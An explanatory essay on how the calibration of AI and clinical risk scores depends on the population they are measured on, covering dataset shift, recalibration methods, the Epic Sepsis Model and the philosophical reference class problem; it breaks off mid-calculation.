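# Dataset shift and the population an AI confidence score is calibrated for

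## What a calibrated confidence score is, and why it needs a population

An AI confidence score is a number from 0 to 1, or a percentage, that a system gives as the probability that its answer or prediction is right. The scores are calibrated if 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Meteorologists used the idea long before machine learning. One dry day does not make a forecast of a 60% chance of rain wrong. The philosopher van Fraassen (1983) explains in *Calibration* that a forecaster who announces that chance on many mornings is calibrated if it rains on 60% of those days.

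Checking whether a confidence score is calibrated requires a set of cases, called the population, which consists of certain people asking certain questions in some setting and over some period. Systems are often used by different people, or for different questions, than those their developers tested them on. Statisticians call this difference dataset shift, and it can leave a calibrated score miscalibrated even though the system itself hasn't changed. Developers can respond by recalibrating, which means changing a model's scores after training so that they are calibrated on a chosen population. People disagree about whether this makes the scores more accurate or swaps one defensible population for another.

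### The definition

Let D stand for the population, treated as a probability distribution from which cases come at random. A score is calibrated on D if, for every value s that the system gives,

P_D(correct | score = s) = s.

A score is calibrated on D if, among many cases drawn from D that receive score s, the share of right answers is s. Many statements of the definition leave out the subscript. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call a predictor calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct, and add that this is a property of a population. A single answer, right or wrong, cannot show that a score of 0.8 was mistaken. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, concludes that calibration can be measured only over a whole dataset, and warns that a model calibrated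 on one dataset may not be calibrated on another.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that calibration depends only on the joint distribution of scores and outcomes. The definition therefore ignores who asked, in which language, and about what. If two populations have the same joint distribution, the score is calibrated for both or for neither, even if all the errors in one population fall on a single group of users.

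For a language model, the score may come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or from a percentage it generates when prompted for one. One of these scores can be calibrated while the other is not. Published calibration figures are scarce for both. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no report of calibration.

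### Calibration error, Brier score and discrimination

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bands of confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. If a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 400 at 60% and gets 55% right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result varies with where the evaluator draws the bands, a choice that researchers rarely justify, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. And since each band pools many cases, overconfidence on some of them can cancel underconfidence on others.

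The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. With a score of 0.8, a right answer costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one costs 0.8² = 0.64. If answers with score p are right a share q of the time, their average cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² penalizes miscalibration and is zero when p equals q. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is small only when q is close to 0 or 1, so a model reduces it by separating answers that are nearly always right from answers that are nearly always wrong. Because q is a frequency within a population, the Brier score depends on the population, just as ECE does.

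Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet. Someone draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that would win, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though a calibrated model would no longer be calibrated.

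A model can be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and it can discriminate without being calibrated. A model that is right 30% of the time and attaches 30% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores don't help a user find the 300 right answers in a thousand. A second model, also right 30% of the time, gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.7 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1 because it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its ECE is 0.52. Valdenegro-Toro classes the constant score as a degenerate case of calibration, and *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, gives it as a reason to report ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC. Real systems can still do worse than a calibrated but uninformative score. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge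 their own answers, five of fifteen models had a worse Brier score than the calibrated-random baseline of 0.1875.

### A thousand answers from two groups

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives every answer a score of 0.8. The questions come from two groups of users, A and B, and half of each group's questions are medical. The right answers divide as follows.

| | Medical questions | Other questions | All questions |
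|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 255 of 300 (85%) | 285 of 300 (95%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Group B | 95 of 200 (47.5%) | 165 of 200 (82.5%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| Both groups | 350 of 500 (70%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Over the whole thousand answers, the score is perfectly calibrated, but it is 10 percentage points too low for group A and 15 points too high for group B. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a broader definition of calibration, under which predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. Group A's 600 scores add up to 480, but 540 of its answers are right. Group B's 400 scores add up to 320, but only 260 of its answers are right. The two errors of 60 cancel, so the scores and the right answers both total 800. The Brier score is 0.16 overall, 0.10 for group A and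 0.25 for group B.

Dividing the answers by topic also breaks the calibration, since 0.8 is too high for medical questions and too low for the rest.

Calibration over the whole thousand also depends on the mix of users. If group B starts asking 80% of the questions, while the model and its accuracy within each group stay the same, overall accuracy becomes 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 65% = 70%. The score of 0.8 is then 10 points too high for the population as a whole.

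### Three kinds of dataset shift

Researchers classify such changes by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y differs. The definitions here follow *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students have learned.

Covariate shift, a shift in the inputs, changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). The mix of cases changes, but for a case of any given description, each outcome is as likely as before. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model that learned to recognise dogs from photographs and then has to recognise them in drawings.

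A shift in the base rate, or label shift, changes P(Y), the share of cases that have the outcome, but not P(X | Y). In the standard example, an infection becomes more common while its symptoms in those who catch it stay the same, so a patient with a cough is more likely to have the infection than a year ago. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for each patient change by the same factor as the odds for the population. A score of 50% that was calibrated where 20% of patients had the disease should drop to about 17% where only 5% have it.

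The remaining kind is concept drift, in which the relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X), changes while P(X) stays the same. After an election brings in a new prime minister, people still ask who the prime minister is in the same words, but the answer that used to be right is now wrong.

Which of these types of shift describes the growth of group B depends on what counts as an input. If the record of each case includes the user's group, only the inputs have shifted, because accuracy within each group is unchanged. If the record includes only the topic, the inputs have not shifted, because half the questions are still medical. The relation between topic and accuracy appears to have changed instead. Accuracy drops from 70% to 55% on medical questions and from 90% to 85% on other questions. The fall in overall accuracy from 80% to 70% does not fit the definition of label shift, although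 it looks like a change of base rate. Label shift would require the make-up of the right answers to stay the same, but group B's share of them rises from 32.5% to about 74%.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that label shift makes sense in medicine, where disease causes symptoms, but is incoherent in weather forecasting, where today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain. Confidence scores for answers are closer to the weather case, because a question comes before its answer.

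### The reference class problem

A score that depended on the group, 0.90 for A and 0.65 for B, would have stayed calibrated as B grew. But topic matters too, and so might language, age or the wording of the question. Grouping by each of these puts the same question in a different class of similar cases, with a different frequency of right answers. The class whose frequency we use as the probability for a single case is its reference class, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

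The Cambridge logician Venn gave an early statement of the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). His example is John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who is thinking of moving to Madeira. In Venn's invented figures, living there harms nine Englishmen in ten and benefits nine consumptives in ten. Both statistics can be true, yet they support opposite advice. Venn held that both describe long series of people, not Smith as an individual, and that the best available series is one whose members share as many of Smith's attributes as possible, provided it is large enough to yield reliable averages. Hans Reichenbach reached much the same rule in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), which was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule's two requirements conflict, because every attribute that brings the class closer to the person also makes it smaller.

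Venn also saw that acting on a choice of class can change the statistics. An insurer could price Smith's move at either rate and be right in the long run, until the consumptives saw the tables, declared their illness and claimed the better terms. The customers still paying the English rate would then no longer be the same mix of people the insurer had used to calculate it.

Calibration does not determine which reference class to use. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains that every calibrated score has a reference class, the group of all cases with that same score. But van Fraassen proved that very different ways of classifying cases can all produce calibrated scores. His forecaster sorts days into any set of classes that do not overlap and announces, for each day, the true frequency of rain in its class. The days given the same chance of rain, r, make up one or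 more whole classes. Rain fell with frequency r in each of those classes, so it fell with frequency r in all of them together. The forecaster is therefore perfectly calibrated however the classes were drawn.

| Basis of the score | Score for a medical question from group B | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers together | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Topic | 0.70 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.66 |
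| Group | 0.65 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.69 |
| Group and topic | 0.475 | 0 | 0.131 | 0.76 |

All four sets of scores are perfectly calibrated on the same thousand answers, yet the probability for the same medical question ranges from 47.5% to 80%. The Brier score and AUROC are best for the finest division, which fits Venn's preference for narrow classes, but they don't show when to stop dividing. If each answer had its own class, the Brier score on these thousand answers would be a perfect zero, but there would be no class from which to estimate a probability for the next question.

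### What recalibrating to group B might achieve

Suppose a developer recalibrates the model to group B, so that answers to those users that used to score 0.80 now score 0.65. There are four accounts of what this achieves. Valdenegro-Toro presents recalibration as a way to improve a model's scores, which fits the view that 0.80 was an error and 0.65 corrects it. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within a group is informative about an individual's probability only if the group is the right reference class for that person. This supports a more sceptical view, that the developer has exchanged one reference class for another. Multicalibration means calibration at every score level within each group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. Work on it suggests that the developer doesn't have to choose between group B and the whole population,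 because one score can be calibrated for both. For Höltgen, every probability is the output of some prediction method and is useful when it is calibrated on the sets of events that matter to a decision, so whether B is the right population depends on what people will use the score for.

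## The view that recalibration corrects an error

Researchers who test clinical prediction models tend to treat poor calibration as an error to correct. These models use facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event. A hospital has little control over who its patients are, and it can compare their predicted risks with what later happened to them. If 1,000 patients had an average predicted risk of 20% and only 100 had the event, the model predicted twice as many events as occurred. Recalibrating the model to correct this makes its scores more accurate for the patients the hospital will use them on.

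*Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) bases its case for calibration on the consequences for patients. A model that overestimates the chance of a live birth after IVF gives couples false hope, however well it ranks them. The paper also compares two heart-risk calculators with almost the same AUROC, one of which would have marked nearly twice as many men for treatment because it overestimated their risk. It recommends updating a poorly calibrated model so that it predicts more accurately for new patients in the same setting. The same reasoning applies to group B in the example of the thousand answers. Its users will act on the score, so it is better to give them 0.65 than 0.80.

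This view doesn't require anyone to know an individual patient's true risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average score match the overall event rate, and weak calibration also requires that the scores be neither too extreme nor too modest. Moderate calibration, the definition used so far, requires the right frequency among patients with the same score. Strong calibration, which they call utopic, would require it for every possible combination of patient characteristics. Recalibration aims for moderate calibration at most, so the accuracy it offers applies to local patients grouped by score.

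### Why no model is validated once and for all

Validation tests a model's predictions against real outcomes, and external validation does so on patients from another place or period. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a good result in one such test cannot establish that a model works in general, because patients and measurements vary and change over time. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) agree in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that nobody can prove that a model is always valid, and they recommend testing it on data that represent its target population.

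Patients differ even between hospitals that apply the same admission criteria. In a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centers had a malignant tumor, against 10% elsewhere. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues also describe a model for predicting deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19, which was tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Overall, deaths came to 65% of the number predicted. But for a new cohort, the 95% prediction interval for that ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the next hospital might see less than a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many. Lowering every score to fit the overall figure would have increased the error wherever the model already underestimated the risk, so these figures favor local correction over a single global one.

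The same entry in a patient's record can also mean different things in different places. When 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumors, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly zero to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted. A model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in personal characteristics and in hospital details such as the type of scanner, the AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. The model had apparently relied on details of hospital routine that may differ at another hospital.

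The calibration of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, worsened over time. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Surgeons may have taken on riskier patients as anesthesia and aftercare improved. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. A correction based on the early figures would have cut the predicted odds of death by about 28%. At the end of the period, it would have lowered the average prediction from 7.6% to roughly 5.6%, still twice the actual rate. A hospital that accepts this view therefore has to keep recalibrating.

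Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues point out that using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors treat the patients with high scores and the treatment works, fewer of those patients will have the event than the model predicted. Recalibrating on these outcomes would lower the scores of the patients the treatment is protecting. The gap between score and outcome is real, but closing it could harm these patients if doctors then stopped treating them.

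### Shifting and stretching the scores

The common methods work on the logarithm of the odds, or logit. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a score of 0.8 has odds of 4, and its logit is ln 4. Given scores and outcomes from a sample of local patients, a statistician can choose two numbers, a and b, and change every score by the rule

logit(new score) = a + b × logit(old score).

The simplest method holds b at 1 and adjusts only a, the intercept, until the average score matches the local event rate. This multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, e^a. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) gives the example of a model for pain after surgery, which gave a new group of patients an average risk of 57.7% when only 36.1% of them had the outcome. The ratio of observed to predicted odds was

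(0.361 / 0.639) ÷ (0.577 / 0.423) = 0.414.

The researchers who tested the model proposed multiplying each patient's odds by this factor, and found that doing so greatly improved calibration.

When high scores are too high and low scores too low, a common result of fitting a complex model to too few patients, the slope b has to change, because changing the intercept a cannot correct both. A slope below 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5. With a = 0 and b = 0.63, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.80 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.20. Logistic recalibration fits a and b together by a logistic regression of the outcomes on the logits of the old scores. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling.

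Temperature scaling uses a single number, the temperature T. A neural network that chooses among several answers first computes a raw value, or logit, for each, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by T before the conversion. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the same as setting a = 0 and b = 1/T, so a temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The choice of T can matter a good deal. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested neural networks that predict risks from tables of patient data, using simulated patients whose true risks were known. For one network with 3,000 patients to learn from, raising the temperature from its default of 0.9 to 1.0 removed about half of the calibration error.

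Isotonic regression fits the rising curve that best matches the local outcomes, without assuming a formula for it. It can therefore follow irregular errors, but it can also fit random noise in the sample. In Ebrahim's simulation, it did worse than adjusting the intercept or the slope, with either 100 or 500 local patients. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, advises against recalibrating at all if the pattern of error differs between validation samples.

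### Correcting for the base rate

A hospital that has no outcomes for individual patients may still know how common the disease is among them. If the base rate is all that separates the two populations, it can correct each score with

new odds = old odds × (target base-rate odds ÷ source base-rate odds).

The source is the population on which the score was calibrated. The formula replaces the source base rate with the target base rate and leaves the evidence about each patient unchanged. For example, a score of 0.8 might come from a population in which half the patients had the disease and be used in a hospital where 20% have it. The score's odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, the source base-rate odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the target base-rate odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The new odds are 4 × 0.25 ÷ 1 = 1, so the score becomes 0.5.

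The formula assumes label shift, so each score must be as common as before both among patients with the disease and among those without it. The score must also have been calibrated in the source population. The table shows 1,000 patients in each population, assuming these conditions hold and the model gives only two scores.

| | Score 0.8 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source population, with disease | 400 | 100 |
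| Source population, without disease | 100 | 400 |
| Target population, with disease | 160 | 40 |
| Target population, without disease | 160 | 640 |

In both populations, 80% of patients with the disease score 0.8, and so do 20% of those without it. In the target population, half of the 320 patients who score 0.8 have the disease, as the formula predicts. If the assumption holds, the share of patients who score 0.8 should fall from 50% to 32%, which a hospital can check before it has any outcomes.

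Suppose that half the patients at the hospital still score 0.8, even though only 20% have the disease. The assumption then fails, and the base-rate correction would give scores of 0.50 and 0.06, which average 28% instead of 20%. Adjusting the intercept to fit the local outcomes would instead multiply the odds by about 0.144, lowering 0.8 to 0.37. Both methods multiply all the odds by one factor, but the base-rate correction infers that factor from an assumption, while the intercept method estimates it from local cases.

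Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a case in which the formula would have adjusted the scores in the wrong direction. Researchers built a model for obstructive coronary artery disease on patients of whom 31% had the disease, then tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The formula would have raised every score, but the Innsbruck outcomes showed that the scores were already too high and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. The researchers improved the calibration by re-estimating the effect of each patient characteristic using the Innsbruck data.

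### Ranking, and the cost of narrow populations

None of these corrections improves how well a model ranks patients by risk within the group being corrected. A strictly increasing correction keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, though isotonic regression can merge neighboring scores into ties. Improving the order requires better predictors or refitting the model to the new data.

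Correcting each group separately can improve the ranking across groups, because it shifts one group's scores relative to another's. Scoring groups A and B separately raised the AUROC on the thousand answers from 0.50 to 0.69. But every answer within a group still has the same score, so the scores don't help a user in group B decide which answers to trust.

Each separate correction needs its own data. To estimate a frequency q to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, takes about

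n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / d²

cases. To pin down group B's accuracy of 65% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 350 answers whose correctness someone has checked. Dividing the users by ten languages and five topics creates 50 groups, and 350 answers from each would come to 17,500. That pays for one average per group and leaves the slope unknown.

Estimating a calibration slope takes more data than estimating an intercept. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculated how many patients a new test of a Covid-19 model would need. Estimating the slope with a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide (roughly 0.85 to 1.15) would take 949 patients, including 408 with the outcome. An interval 0.2 wide would take 2,137. They also simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model on only 100 patients each. Among patients with a predicted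 risk of 90%, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100% across these tests. Their calculation is for testing a model, but logistic recalibration estimates the same slope, so the corrected scores would be subject to the same imprecision. If a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients, collecting 949 of them takes about 19,000 admissions. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) reports a similar figure for detecting that a model needs recalibrating. For a model with a slope of 0.8 and a moderate error in its intercept, an 80% chance of detection takes close to 1,000 randomly chosen records.

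With too few cases, recalibration can make the scores worse. In one of Ebrahim's simulations, 10% of patients had the event, so a local sample of 100 contained about ten events. Logistic recalibration on samples of that size increased the average gap between predicted and true risk from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Samples of 500 improved the scores greatly only when the original model was poor, and they slightly worsened several models trained on 3,000 patients. On real clinical data, though, recalibrating on 500 local patients largely corrected the errors caused by a change in the event rate. Recalibration helps when it removes more error than the noise it adds, and narrowing the population always adds noise.

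### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that gives every patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The second version, released in 2022, can be trained on data from a hospital's own past patients.

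In independent tests, the original model ranked patients poorly. Researchers at the University of Michigan measured an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and at the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how sepsis was defined, as Epic used billing codes and the researchers used clinical criteria. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, obtained an AUROC of 0.65, and estimated that 99.7% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would explain.

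The second version ranks patients better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both at four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the first. Each system had tuned the second version to its own patients, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of local training from that of the new design. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version without local training at three hospitals around Boston and still found an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay, which suggests that much of the gain came from the design. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC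 dropped to 0.62.

The record on calibration is weaker. The Michigan researchers found the original model poorly calibrated. For the new version, Wong and colleagues report the score at which each health system would catch 60% of its sepsis cases, along with the share of flagged patients who later developed sepsis.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
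|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

If the score were a calibrated percentage, at least 37% of the patients who reached a score of 37 at Emory would have developed sepsis, but only 25% did. The shortfall is small at Michigan and large at MetroHealth, so the same score corresponds to a different risk at each site even after local tuning.

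Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, their own health system, and then tested it on 198,494 later ones. They warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and call the calibration relatively poor. The calibration error was 0.05 under the definition of sepsis used in training. A model that gave every encounter a score of zero would have had a smaller error, 0.029, because only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis. With 5,832 sepsis cases in the test data, this health system has more than enough data for a logistic recalibration. The same step could have turned the original model's scores at Michigan into usable probabilities, but the AUROC would have stayed at 0.63.

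Before a hospital can recalibrate, it has to decide what counts as a case. In the same encounters, Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases of sepsis under the definition common in research, 3,881 under the one used for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one based on the rules for hospital quality reporting. Scores recalibrated to the research definition would predict about two and a half times as many cases as there are under the quality-reporting definition. The rate also depends on whether the hospital counts patients or alerts. With an alert threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of the hourly alerts came within eight hours of it. Deployment determines which patients are scored, but the hospital still has to choose the outcome and the period before it can measure a gap between predicted and observed rates.

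## The view that recalibration picks another reference class

A hospital that recalibrates a model has to choose an outcome, a period and a group of patients. Every patient belongs to many groups with different event rates. On the sceptical view, recalibration moves a score from one of these rates to another, and calling the new score correct assumes that someone has already found the right group.

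### Hájek's two problems

The philosopher Alan Hájek separates two problems in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). The metaphysical problem is which class, if any, gives an event its true probability. The epistemological problem is which class should guide a person forming a belief or making a decision.

Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects all the main accounts of probability, though philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as frequency within a class. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, examines the account that defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, someone may give the sun a 99% chance of exploding tomorrow, provided they give it a 1% chance of not exploding. To rule this out,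 beliefs must also fit evidence such as observed frequencies, and the person must then choose a class in which to observe those frequencies.

Hájek answers the metaphysical problem by holding that all probability is conditional. He takes P(X | C), the probability of X given C, as basic, whereas textbooks usually start from P(X), the probability of X, and define P(X | C) as P(X and C)/P(C). Asking for the probability of X without a condition is then like asking how far away Paris is without giving a starting point. In the example of the thousand answers, the model is right 80% of the time over all answers, 65% given a user from group B, 70% given a medical question and 47.5% given both. These figures don't conflict, and there is no further fact about which is the true probability.

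Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. Suppose a user in group B has asked about a drug dose and is wondering whether to check the answer with a pharmacist. All four conditional probabilities are true of the case, but the user needs one to act on. Computer scientists face the same problem when they define calibration. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) defines it using a function that sorts cases into groups, and equates choosing that function with the reference class problem. A developer can state which grouping the scores are calibrated for, but the user still has to decide whether to rely on that grouping.

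### What a score means for one person

Lily Hu developed the argument against a claim about fairness made by several philosophers and legal scholars. They conclude that a risk score means the same thing for everyone if it is calibrated within each racial group, so that a score of 8 out of 10 corresponds to an 80% risk in every group. Brian Hedden writes that such scores have the same evidential value whichever group a person belongs to. Robert Long asks how confident a decision-maker should be that a given individual has the property in question. Deborah Hellman worries that if a high score means something different for black and white people, nobody knows how much to believe it in a particular case.

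*Does calibration mean what they say it means* replies that real people belong to many groups at once. A score can be calibrated within some of these groups and miscalibrated within others. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within all of them, because anyone can group an imperfect predictor's mistakes together. For example, the 200 wrong answers among the thousand form a group in which every answer has a score of 0.8 and none is right. Calibration within a group therefore determines what a score means for a person only if that group is the right reference class for them. The writers Hu criticises give no argument that it is.

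Hu's example is an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in each of eight groups, divided by race, age and sex. The scores are calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily, a white woman aged 20, is one of the people with an 8.

| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
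| White women | 65% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Adding facts about Emily first lowers the figure from 80% to 65% and then raises it to 70%. Interpreting everyone's score this way would also require the chosen groups to include the right class for each person scored. If race alone were enough, learning Emily's sex, or that she has a disability, should leave the estimate unchanged. A general method for finding the right class wouldn't help either, because someone who had one could look up the frequency in that class directly and wouldn't need calibration as a safeguard.

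The step about perfect predictors relies on groups that nobody can identify in advance, since a user cannot pick out the 200 wrong answers before checking them. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) tests forecasts only on subsets chosen without looking at the outcomes, and an imperfect forecaster can in principle pass every such test. But Hu's argument does not need this step, because Emily's sex is known in advance and grouping by sex is enough to break the calibration.

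Hedden's best reply is that calibration protects people only from being treated unfairly because of their group membership. That is a weaker guarantee than fairness to the individual in every respect, so it might not require the individual's true probability. Hu answers that this reply still takes one group's statistics as the relevant ones. It also assumes that a person's score is wrong because they belong to that group, which a statistic alone cannot establish. A defender could claim only that scores mean the same thing on average across groups, but Hu thinks this offers little comfort to the person being scored.

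This point is hard to answer when it concerns fairness to individuals, but it has less force against a developer who wants accuracy over many answers. Lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.65 on group B's 400 answers reduces their Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2275, and the developer can establish this without knowing the probability for any single answer. Hu leaves open whether calibration may be worth having for reasons other than what a person's score means.

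### What happens inside group B

The improvement is uneven, though, because the model does much worse on group B's medical questions than on its others.

| Group B's questions | Share right | Error of the old score, 0.80 | Error of the new score, 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 47.5% | 32.5 points too high | 17.5 points too high |
| Other | 82.5% | 2.5 points too low | 17.5 points too low |

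Recalibration makes the confidence score less accurate for a member of group B who never asks medical questions. The Brier score still improves for the group as a whole because the reduction in the large error on medical questions outweighs the increase in the small error on other questions.

This is the example's strongest support for the sceptical view. The developer has made the scores more accurate for group B on average, but 0.65 isn't the probability that any particular answer is right. For half the group, it is less accurate than the score it replaced.

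### The gatecrashers

In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented a case in which most of the crowd at a rodeo got in without paying. *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (Bolinger, 2020) describes an event with 500 spectators but only 25 tickets sold. A given spectator, Alfred, is 95% likely not to have paid, yet it seems wrong for a court to find him liable on that basis alone.

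In another of Bolinger's versions of the case, which Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Alfred belongs to more than one class. Of 1,000 spectators, only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are former boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout, so there are no statistics on others in that class. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him as a spectator, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian.

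Taken together, however, these counts are more informative than the three percentages. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them must have been both. Alfred is the only person who was both, so he paid. With 20 payers among 2,000 spectators, the percentages would be the same, but the counts would no longer show whether he paid. Choosing a reference class is a real problem in that larger crowd, but the original example shows the risk of picking one before working out what all the numbers jointly imply.

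Bolinger concludes that a person may match their confidence to the rate in a class only if they are justified in treating that class as the relevant one. For objects such as tumors, knowing that the class captures the causes at work can justify this. A developer could apply the same test to group B. If the model does badly for these users because many of them write in a language it handles poorly, then language defines the better class, and the developer should not apply the group's 65% to a user in group B who writes in English.

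### Angelina Jolie's 87%

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* about having a preventive double mastectomy. She carries a faulty BRCA1 gene, and reported that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, adding that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid traces the figure to the website of the testing company Myriad Genetics, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in BRCA1 or BRCA2. The figure describes a class of people, and Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to treat it as her own risk.

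The doctors could have used other classes, such as BRCA1 carriers alone or carriers of the same age with a similar family history. Dawid sees great practical value in frequencies among people like the patient. But a doctor can treat such a frequency as the patient's own risk only if the class captures every relevant characteristic or the doctor knows nothing else relevant about the patient, and neither condition is realistic.

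Dawid's example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam, is closer to the case of group B. We could estimate Karl's chance of failing as the share of his other exams that he has failed, or as the share of other students who fail statistics. Each estimate is defensible given the information it uses, but the two will usually differ. The record on group B is like Karl's record in other subjects, and the record on medical questions is like other students' results in statistics.

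Someone with both records should try to combine them. Among the thousand answers, being in group B lowers the share of right answers by 15 percentage points, and being medical lowers it by 10. If these effects simply add up, a medical question from group B has an 80 − 15 − 10 = 55% chance of a right answer. If the odds multiply instead, the calculation is

(0.65 / 0.35) × (0.70 / 0.30) ÷ (0.80 / 0.20) = 1.083,

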